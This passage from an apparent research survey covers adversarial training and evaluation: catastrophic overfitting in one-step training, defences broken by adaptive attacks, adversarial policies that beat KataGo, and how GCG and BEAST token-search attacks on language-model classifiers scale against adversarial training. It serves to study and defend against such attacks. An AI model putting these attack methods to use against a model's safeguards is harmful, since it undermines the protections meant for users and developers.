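Until then, the loss that PGD found was on average at most 5% higher than the loss after one step, and training with the one-step attack produced real robustness. A developer who monitored only accuracy against the training attack would have seen it double just as the network lost all its protection against PGD.

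To look for the cause, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a tiny network with one layer of four filters, small pattern detectors applied across the whole image. It collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small differences between neighbouring pixels, so even slight noise switched many ReLU units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

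Wong and colleagues found that starting the single step at a random point in the box remedies the problem with little extra computation. They tested each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Search used in training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy against PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
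| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

With a suitable step size, training against a one-step attack gave most of the robustness of training against a seven-step attack in less than a fifth of the time. An exact solver confirmed that the gain did not come from a weak test. On small MNIST networks, it proved that 96.8% of digits were robust at ε = 0.1 after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after forty-step training.

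Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the training examples more varied, since a step from the original image always lands on a corner of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every result to a corner. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training, so the variety was unnecessary. They argued instead that a random start makes the total change smaller on average, and that a linear estimate is more accurate over a shorter distance. In support of this, a step of 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy, against 45.60% for training with the random start.

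On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest ε at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy against PGD was 0% at 10/255. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), random-start training collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Training without a random start stayed robust if it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began.

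Detecting the collapse takes only a little more search power than the training attack has. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell. The resulting network had 38.86% accuracy against PGD, but only 71.14% on unmodified images.

### Defences that failed under adapted attacks

One-step training produces gradient masking by accident, but many published defences had it built into their design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Some processed the image with operations without a usable gradient, and others added randomness that made any single gradient unreliable. A few used a chain of computations so long that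 the gradient vanished or exploded.

Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each case. When a defence used an operation without a gradient, they ran the real operation forwards but computed gradients through a smooth approximation. For a randomised defence, they averaged gradients over many random choices. Six of the seven defences fell to 9% accuracy or less, and the seventh to 55%.

The other two defences used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, consistent with the original claims. The other network was trained on one-step examples and on multi-step examples made in advance for a different network. It kept only 15%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by half as much.

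The original evaluations often missed these failures for reasons other than a lack of compute. One defence that Uesato and colleagues broke in 2018 used a neural network to clean each image before classification. Its designers had tested it on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, and it scored 75% in a replication of that test. But the cleaning network had usable gradients, and ordinary PGD applied to the whole system reduced accuracy to 0%. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that later evaluations often broke defences with standard attacks that already existed when the defences appeared.

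Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients. For example, a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, or random sampling finds failures that a gradient search misses. Researchers then began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because the signs don't cover every kind of masking.

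Even designers who tried to adapt their attacks often missed weaknesses in their defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from major conferences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

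The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to the design of each. Ehghaghi and colleagues recount that the original evaluations, which often used fixed sets of attack prompts, had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

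The 2018 ICLR results are the best guide to how common such failures were, because Athalye and colleagues covered every defence at the conference that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker but offered no proof. However, most of the defences they broke did not rely mainly on adversarial training. The results are strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate in the designers' own tests, but much weaker evidence about how far the effects of a good attack search in training extend.

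### Multi-step training under stronger attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a better test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a new loss function. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth is a random search that needs no gradients. Together they may use 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries on each image.

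AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 48 of 49 published networks, 13 of them by more than ten points. The losses varied widely. Among 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, 15 lost less than five points and nine lost more than ten.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was in the durable group. In 2017 they reported 50.0% accuracy against the seven-step training attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Croce and Hein give 47.04% as the previously reported figure and measured 44.04% with AutoAttack. Accuracy was therefore about two to three points lower than in the earlier tests and six points lower than against the training attack, although AutoAttack could use about 270 times as many gradient iterations as the training attack. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 89.3% under the largest search of 2017 to 88.5% under AutoAttack.

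The separate attacks in the ensemble help distinguish robust networks from those that mask their gradients. The table compares two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with defences by Zhang and Xu (2020), Wang and Zhang (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Reported accuracy | PGD version, usual loss | PGD version, new loss | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step training (2017) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
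| One step from a random point (2020) | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.21% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the first two networks, the two PGD versions differ by less than three points. On the other three, PGD with the usual loss makes the networks look far more robust than they are, and the new loss exposes most of the failures.

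The usual loss can make PGD fail when a network's output scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves the network's answers unchanged but moves its predicted probability for the top class towards 1. The gradient of the usual loss then becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein found a network that kept 79.67% accuracy against their version of PGD with the usual loss, but only 40.22% against AutoAttack. When they divided that network's scores by a constant before attacking it, ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Their new loss avoids the problem because it depends only on ratios of differences between scores.

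Adding compute to an attack that already worked well made little difference. One network had a reported accuracy of 52.81% under its designers' attack, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%. This agreement suggests that known methods would find few more failures, though both attacks could be missing the same ones.

Two MNIST results indicate how many failures an attack might miss. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the gradient-free random search reduced accuracy to 88.56%. The two PGD versions reduced it only to 90.57%, so these gradient-based attacks missed some failures. Another network had a proof that its accuracy could not fall below 93.32% for any perturbation in the same box. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed failures on at most 0.64% of the test images.

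A network can hold up almost as well against stronger attacks as against the one used in training and still not be very robust. AutoAttack succeeded on about 49% of the images that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified correctly before the attack. The seven-step attack used in training succeeded on about 43%. Most of the failures under AutoAttack were therefore ones that the training attack could also find on new images, but that training had not removed.

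### Why a short search was enough

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 explanation starts from their finding that PGD reaches similar losses from 100,000 random starts. The local maxima it found were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the corresponding changes to the image were nearly perpendicular to each other. PGD had therefore found many separate failures of similar severity.

If nearly all the peaks in the loss have similar heights, a search does not need to find the highest one, because almost any peak gives a good estimate of the worst loss. Once a network has learned to lower the peaks the search finds, misleading the search would do little to reduce its training loss further. Extra restarts would also add little in testing. This explanation would not hold for a network with an isolated, much higher peak.

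Comparing seven training steps with 1,900 test iterations also understates the amount of searching done in training, because PGD starts from a new random point each time training returns to an image. Wong and colleagues list 205 epochs for the CIFAR-10 method of Mądry and colleagues. At seven steps per epoch, that makes 1,435 gradient steps for each training image, though the network changes during training. But these repeated searches cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-step network that scored 43.21% against AutoAttack had trained for only 30 epochs, with 30 search steps per image.

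A change to one-step training provides the most direct evidence that the search's accuracy matters more than its length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, that grows as the gradient at an image becomes less aligned with the gradient at a random point nearby. The search still took one step, but the penalty kept the network close enough to linear for that step to work. This prevented the collapse at every ε they tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. The penalty roughly tripled the training time, and the networks were still somewhat less robust than those trained with ten steps.

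These experiments confirm the weakest version of the argument about comparable attackers, which is that success against the training attack doesn't guarantee success against a stronger one. A network can score 86.7% against a one-step attack and 0% against one with several steps. The claim that a stronger attacker will usually succeed is too broad. It held for networks whose training search had become inaccurate, but on networks trained with a nearly optimal search, a search budget hundreds of times larger exposed few additional failures.

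This difference appears in the value of q in the earlier bound on worst-case risk, R* ≤ s(A, f) / q. If AutoAttack found every failure on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, their seven-step attack found about 86% of them, so q averaged about 0.86. For a collapsed network, q for the one-step attack is close to zero. Developers needed a stronger search than the training attack to estimate either value.

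The protection also applies only within the threat model used in training. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell sharply soon after the attacker could change pixels by more than the 0.3 used in training. A nearly optimal search may also not be available for other kinds of input. In early 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* described attacks on image classifiers as generally reliable, but automated attacks on language models as still weak. The automated attacks typically succeeded well under 100% of the time even on undefended models, and skilled human attackers did better.

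## Adversarial training in Go, where the attacker also learns

On images, a short gradient search often finds an input almost as damaging as the worst one allowed. This doesn't work in the board game Go, because an attacker has to choose a long series of moves and the program's replies change the position along the way. Researchers therefore train a second program to attack the first.

### Self-play as a search for failures

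In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure this look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals match the outcome of the look-ahead and its estimates match the results of the games.

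Self-play is adversarial training in which the opponent searches for moves that lead to positions the program handles badly. Training on those games corrects the mistakes, and the opponent improves along with the program. But both players use the same network, so if it misjudges some type of position, they both misjudge it, and neither has a reason to steer towards it.

Game theory has a measure of what such an opponent can miss. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and a best response to a fixed policy π is the opposing policy σ with the highest expected result against it. If u(σ, π) is that result and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly, then

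exploitability of π = (max over σ of u(σ, π)) − v

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, v is 0. Choosing uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. But if self-play has only ever produced rock and scissors, training settles on rock, because rock never loses to either of them.

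Idealised versions of self-play avoid this problem and provably converge to a policy with zero exploitability. In the classic version, each player computes an exact best response to the opponent's past play. Nobody can do that in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, just as a measured attack success rate does for worst-case risk.

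Results against ordinary opponents are a poor substitute for testing against a trained attacker. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched in head-to-head play were 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them, though it ran that test only once per agent.

### An adversary trained against a frozen program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, but lost to amateurs. Because KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Some researchers had expected strong Go programs to escape such cycles, which they thought would become rarer as players improve.

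The adversary played against a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained only on its own moves from those games. It had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. When the adversary looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first faced earlier versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more visits.

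The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and repeated the attack.

The second adversary found the cyclic attack. It leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

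This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, where a single move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more. More look-ahead helped, but it was not a practical defence. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%.

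People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and he also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, Korea's top player, needed a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo with conventional play in July 2026, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

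Although KataGo had been in public use since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Self-play probably missed the cyclic attack because large rings of stones rarely occur in normal games. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that the network learned a simple local rule for judging whether a group is safe. Such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it with a correct one.

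### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

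Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by attacking each with newly trained adversaries.

**Training on adversarial positions.** By December 2023, Wu had raised the share of games that started from special positions to a few tenths of a percent. A new cyclic attacker still won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a different weakness. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a repetition rule then stops KataGo from recapturing.

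Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024 the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of adversarial training on the 2022 network. In each round, they trained the program against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved program. Games against the attacker made up 18% of the program's training games, and the rest were self-play. The final program beat all the earlier attackers in most games when it had at least 16 visits. It was only slightly weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of games to the original network.

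The attacker from the ninth round, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Two other attackers, trained without access to any of the intermediate programs, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested this might explain why they misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at a superhuman level with 65,536 visits.

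The original adversary had never played this program but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the vulnerability, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

The table gives compute in days of work by one V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Each attacker's total includes the compute used to train the network it started from.

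| Program | Attacker's compute | Program's compute | Attacker wins, 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 21,681 | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, gift attack | 1,865 | 33,482 | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic attack | 4,476 | 33,482 | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 41,511 | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds, ninth attacker | 7,337 | 28,296 | – | 59% | 42% |
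| Nine rounds, first separate attacker | 1,401 | 28,296 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds, second separate attacker | 2,434 | 28,296 | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | 2,632 | 563 | – | – | 78% |

The attackers' wins did not depend on looking further ahead. With no look-ahead at all, the gift attacker and the two separate attackers still won between 13% and 29% of games against victims using 512 visits. In every other test, the attackers used 600 visits per move. Pelrine also reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, and used one of them to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

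There is little later evidence about these defences. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network, which reduced the cyclic attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 existing games by the original adversary and did not train a new attacker against their network. The defences that Tseng and colleagues broke had also done well against old attacks.

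KataGo has since released transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said people can now beat the best Go programs with deliberately chaotic play. His claim is anecdotal and doesn't establish whether the newest networks are vulnerable.

### What attack and defence cost

Attackers and defenders in Go train similar networks on the same game, so their compute is easy to compare. Tseng and colleagues use a version of the work factor that counts the compute used to train the adversary and caps the adversary's compute per move at that of the program it attacks.

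For a 50% win rate, this work factor cannot exceed the compute used to train the program, because anyone who repeated that training would get an equal player. The attackers needed much less. At 65,536 visits, one beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, using 9% of KataGo's training compute. The vision transformer is an apparent exception in the table because most of its attacker's total went into the original adversary. The further training took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 spent training the vision transformer.

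These ratios overstate how much compute defence took, because most of KataGo's compute went into learning to play Go. Over the nine rounds, training the program took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about eighteen times as much. In each round, learning to beat a known attacker took 8 to 85 GPU-days, while finding the next attack took 238 to 1,195.

A developer who uses this method has to train both the defender and the attacker. The nine-round defence, including the original adversary, added about 6,600 GPU-days to the compute needed for the program. The first separate attacker took 1,401 GPU-days to train, about a fifth as much.

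How well this training protected the program depends on the program's look-ahead. At 256 visits, the first separate attacker was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, the same attacker had made almost no progress by the end of its training. The ninth-round attacker succeeded at that setting, but it had trained against every earlier version of the program, which an outsider could not normally do.

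The work factor for an outsider at 4,096 visits is therefore unknown. A longer period without progress would not settle the question, because the original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts.

Wu's defence used much less compute. KataGo's training took about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went into games that started from adversarial positions, the defence used about 55 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues used 293 GPU-days to adapt an existing adversary to beat that defence. The result shows that a small amount of adversarial training was not enough, but it tells us little about what a large amount could do.

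### Failures under fixed rules

The rules of Go fix the threat model. An attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, and KataGo trained under the same rules. The cyclic attack consists entirely of legal moves, so KataGo's developers can't say that the attacker did something outside the threat model, as developers of image classifiers sometimes can when an attacker changes a picture in a way they had not planned for. KataGo failed because the search during training had not reached the positions this attack creates.

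Perfect play in Go is infeasible, so every program must have weaknesses, and they should be judged by how hard they are to find and avoid. The cyclic attack is easy to avoid, since a human amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the small group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if no such substitution would reliably improve its result, and none of the defended programs met this standard. Difficulty doesn't excuse KataGo's failure either. Unlike the task Bubeck and colleagues built, this one is not too hard to learn, because a novice can learn the right response from a short explanation.

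The experiments also support the premise that fixing the failures a search finds does not necessarily fix the others. All nine attackers in the repeated rounds used cyclic attacks, which differed mainly in the size, shape and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the program had to learn each variant separately.

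### Whether more varied opponents would help

The defended programs had trained against only a narrow set of attacks. The program in the repeated rounds trained against nine attackers, each developed from the previous one, whereas an image classifier gets a new adversarial example every time training returns to an image. Three of the nine were weak because Tseng and colleagues lacked the resources to train them for longer. Since the program learned to beat each known attack quickly, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust.

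The main obstacle is the amount of compute needed to find attacks. Some methods train a whole population of agents with different strategies, so that each agent meets opponents unlike itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two other approaches. MAESTRO varies the opponent and the environment together during training, and MADRID looks for a diverse set of situations in which an agent fails, without training an adversary. A search of this kind could supply many more examples for the same compute. The resulting program would still have to be tested against a newly trained attacker, since every defence in these experiments did well against the old ones.

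Whether variety would be enough depends on how many kinds of failure exist. According to a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo may have one or two faults that adversarial training could remove, or there may always be another exploit to find.

The evidence is mixed. The cyclic attacker that beat the December 2023 version almost always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had left it fewer options. But the gift attack was a new kind of failure, and cyclic attacks kept working after more than a year of training against them. With so few defended programs, researchers cannot yet plot how the compute needed for an attack grows with the amount of adversarial training, as they have begun to do for language models.

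## Attacker compute against model size in language models

Howe and colleagues attacked small language models of many sizes before and after adversarial training, and recorded the compute used for attack and defence. At every size tested, attackers could offset a doubling of defence compute by less than doubling their own. But the trend across model sizes favoured defenders, who might eventually gain the advantage.

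An earlier version of the same paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), reported mixed results, with rough parity between attack and defence on some tasks and an advantage for the attacker on others.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia suits comparisons between model sizes because all its models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text.

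They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which normally scores possible next tokens, with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained the classifiers on six tasks: recognising spam emails, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two assistant replies, picking the less harmful of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. Before any attack, every model was more than 85% accurate on four tasks, but none reached 75% on the two that compare replies. A seventh task tests whether Qwen2.5 models that write free text refuse harmful requests.

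An attack's success is easy to measure in classification. Adding a few stray tokens to a spam email doesn't make it genuine, so a classifier that then labels it genuine is wrong.

Random search, the weakest of the three attacks, tries ten random tokens at a time until one set works or the budget runs out. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven best candidates at each step. GCG, the gradient-guided token search described earlier, is the strongest and adds ten tokens.

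Attack compute is easiest to compare across model sizes as a share of the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on general text. Howe and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token, and that computing gradients takes another 4. One GCG iteration needs one gradient and 128 trial runs. On a 300-token email, an iteration takes about 79,000 FLOPs per parameter, compared with 1.8 trillion for Pythia's pretraining. It therefore uses about 4 × 10^−8 of pretraining compute, whatever the size of the Pythia model.

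### Model size without adversarial training

Larger models were usually harder to attack. The early version of the paper reports that, on film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no clear difference on the word-length task. These comparisons depend on stopping the attack early, because the success rate approached 100% with more iterations.

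Chance explains part of the inconsistency. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia checkpoints from the last 3% of pretraining on the same tasks. The checkpoints should have been almost interchangeable, yet their robustness varied widely. Differences between checkpoints, or between random seeds, could outweigh the effect of a twofold and sometimes a tenfold difference in model size. Comparing one small model with one large one therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

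On the task with harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models did better before and after the attack. Howe and colleagues describe these results as initial, and did not adversarially train the models that write free text.

### How success grows with attack compute

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. If ρ is the attack success rate and C is the attacker's compute, the results for each model roughly follow a straight line:

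log10(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log10(C) + b

The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, and ten times as much compute multiplies these odds by 10^a, where a is the slope. If a is 1 and an attack starts with a 1% success rate, ten times the compute raises the rate to 9%, a hundred times raises it to 50%, and a thousand times raises it to 91%.

The slope depends heavily on the attack algorithm. On spam, it was between roughly 1 and 2 for GCG against the Pythia models, but only between about 0.1 and 0.35 for random search. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by 25 at a slope of 1.4, but by only 1.6 at a slope of 0.2. If every email were equally easy to misclassify, random search would have a slope of at least 1, because doubling the number of tries doubles the success rate when that rate is low. The much lower slope suggests that some emails are far easier to attack than others.

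Howe and colleagues also measured how the slope changes with model size. A negative number in the table means extra compute helps an attacker less against larger models. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted trend explains.

| Models and attack | Task | Change in slope per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GCG | Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Pythia, GCG | Helpful replies | −0.33 | 0.80 |
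| Pythia, GCG | Harmless replies | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, GCG | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pythia, GCG | Password match | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pythia, GCG | Word length | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pythia, BEAST | Harmless replies | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Pythia, BEAST | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | Harmless replies | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Harmless replies | −0.24 | 0.47 |
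| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |

The effect on film reviews is large. If the slope is 2 for a model with 10 million parameters, the trend predicts 1.58 for one with 100 million, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by 38 instead of 100. But only two of the twelve trends explain more than half of the variation, and in four the slope rises with model size. The Qwen2.5 trends are also based on only four or five models each. These results support the claim that attacks scale worse against larger models on some tasks, but not in general.

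### Adversarial training at different sizes

In each round of the training loop, up to 800 of the 1,000 training examples came from the pool of attacked examples, with a preference for recent and high-loss ones. The search grew from 8 GCG iterations at the start of training to 64 at the end, because a search of fixed length rarely succeeded in later rounds. To spend similar compute on every model, Howe and colleagues ran 60 rounds on the smallest Pythia models, 8 on the model with about a billion parameters, and 5 on the largest.

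On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unmodified examples usually stayed the same or rose.

Adversarial training also used compute far more efficiently than making the model larger. In the early version of the paper, size helped most on film reviews, where increasing pretraining compute about thirtyfold cut GCG's success rate from 99% to 15%. On the same task, adversarial training cut it from 95% to 2% with less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

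Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute, because each round required more. Part of their advantage in rounds may come from the training schedule, which exposed them to stronger attacks earlier. In round 5, a larger model on the five-round schedule faced a search of 64 iterations, while a smaller model on the 60-round schedule faced one of about 13. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, though. In the July 2024 experiments, which covered Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters, Howe and colleagues used the same ten-iteration search at every size, and the larger models still became robust in fewer rounds.

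After adversarial training, attack success started lower but still rose smoothly with attack compute, and no model became robust enough that extra compute stopped helping. Before adversarial training, an attack on the spam task that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

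### The price of a 2% success rate

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute needed to attack one example with a 2% chance of success against the total compute used for adversarial training. The attack compute is the work factor for a 2% success rate under one kind of attack. After different amounts of training, they ran the attack on 500 test examples and recorded how many attack iterations it took for the success rate to pass 2%. For example, if the rate was 1% after three iterations and 4% after four, they estimated that it reached 2% after 3.33 iterations.

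Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of a curve is a scaling exponent. If the slope is β, the compute the attacker needs grows as the defence compute raised to the power β. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs. All the slopes were below 1. Howe and colleagues give no numerical values for the slopes, so the table uses illustrative ones.

| Slope β | Attacker's cost after the defence compute doubles | Increase in defence compute that raises the attacker's cost tenfold |
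|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.19 | × 10,000 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 100 |
| 0.75 | × 1.68 | × 22 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 |

At a slope of 0.5, doubling the defence compute multiplies the compute an attacker needs by √2, or about 1.41. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender has to use four times as much. The attacker's requirement can still rise without limit, but each further increase of the same size takes more defence compute than the last.

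The 2% threshold makes these estimates noisy. It amounts to ten successes in 500 examples, and a test of that size could easily measure anything between 1% and 3% when the true rate is 2%. The threshold also reflects only the easiest examples. An attacker who has to get one particular email past a filter may need much more compute, and that amount could grow faster or slower with adversarial training than these estimates suggest.

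The slope also depends on the attack method. The early version used a 5% threshold and found slopes near 1 in some settings. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), a co-author of the paper, described the compute an attacker needs as growing in proportion to the defence compute. In the final version, every slope was below 1, and the defender did even worse when the test attack differed from the training attack.

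### How larger models move the curve

Even with a slope below 1 at every model size, defenders could win in the long run, because developers can also train larger models. Howe and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether larger models keep shifting the curve up and to the left, so that the attacker needs more compute and the defender needs less. If the trend in their data continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it.

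When the plot measures compute in FLOPs, part of this shift arises because a larger model uses more compute per step. Suppose a model with ten times as many parameters is no more robust, so it needs the same number of training rounds and an attack succeeds after the same number of iterations. Each round and each iteration now takes ten times the compute, which moves the whole curve up and to the right by a factor of ten. At a slope of 0.5, the new curve lies above the old one by a factor of 10/√10, or about 3.2. The larger model looks more robust at any given amount of defence compute, but if the developer runs the same number of rounds as before, both the developer and the attacker use ten times as much compute.

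Some of the paper's plots express both costs as shares of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for the Pythia models. For the defender to really gain, a larger model would have to need fewer rounds or withstand more iterations. The results suggest that larger models do need fewer rounds. But in the same experiments, adversarial training didn't widen the larger models' initial lead in robustness, and models of all sizes improved at similar rates. The long-run argument therefore depends mainly on larger models continuing to need fewer rounds.

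Gleave drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the early results. In his view, attackers still had a strong advantage, and larger models did not change this much because they were harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.
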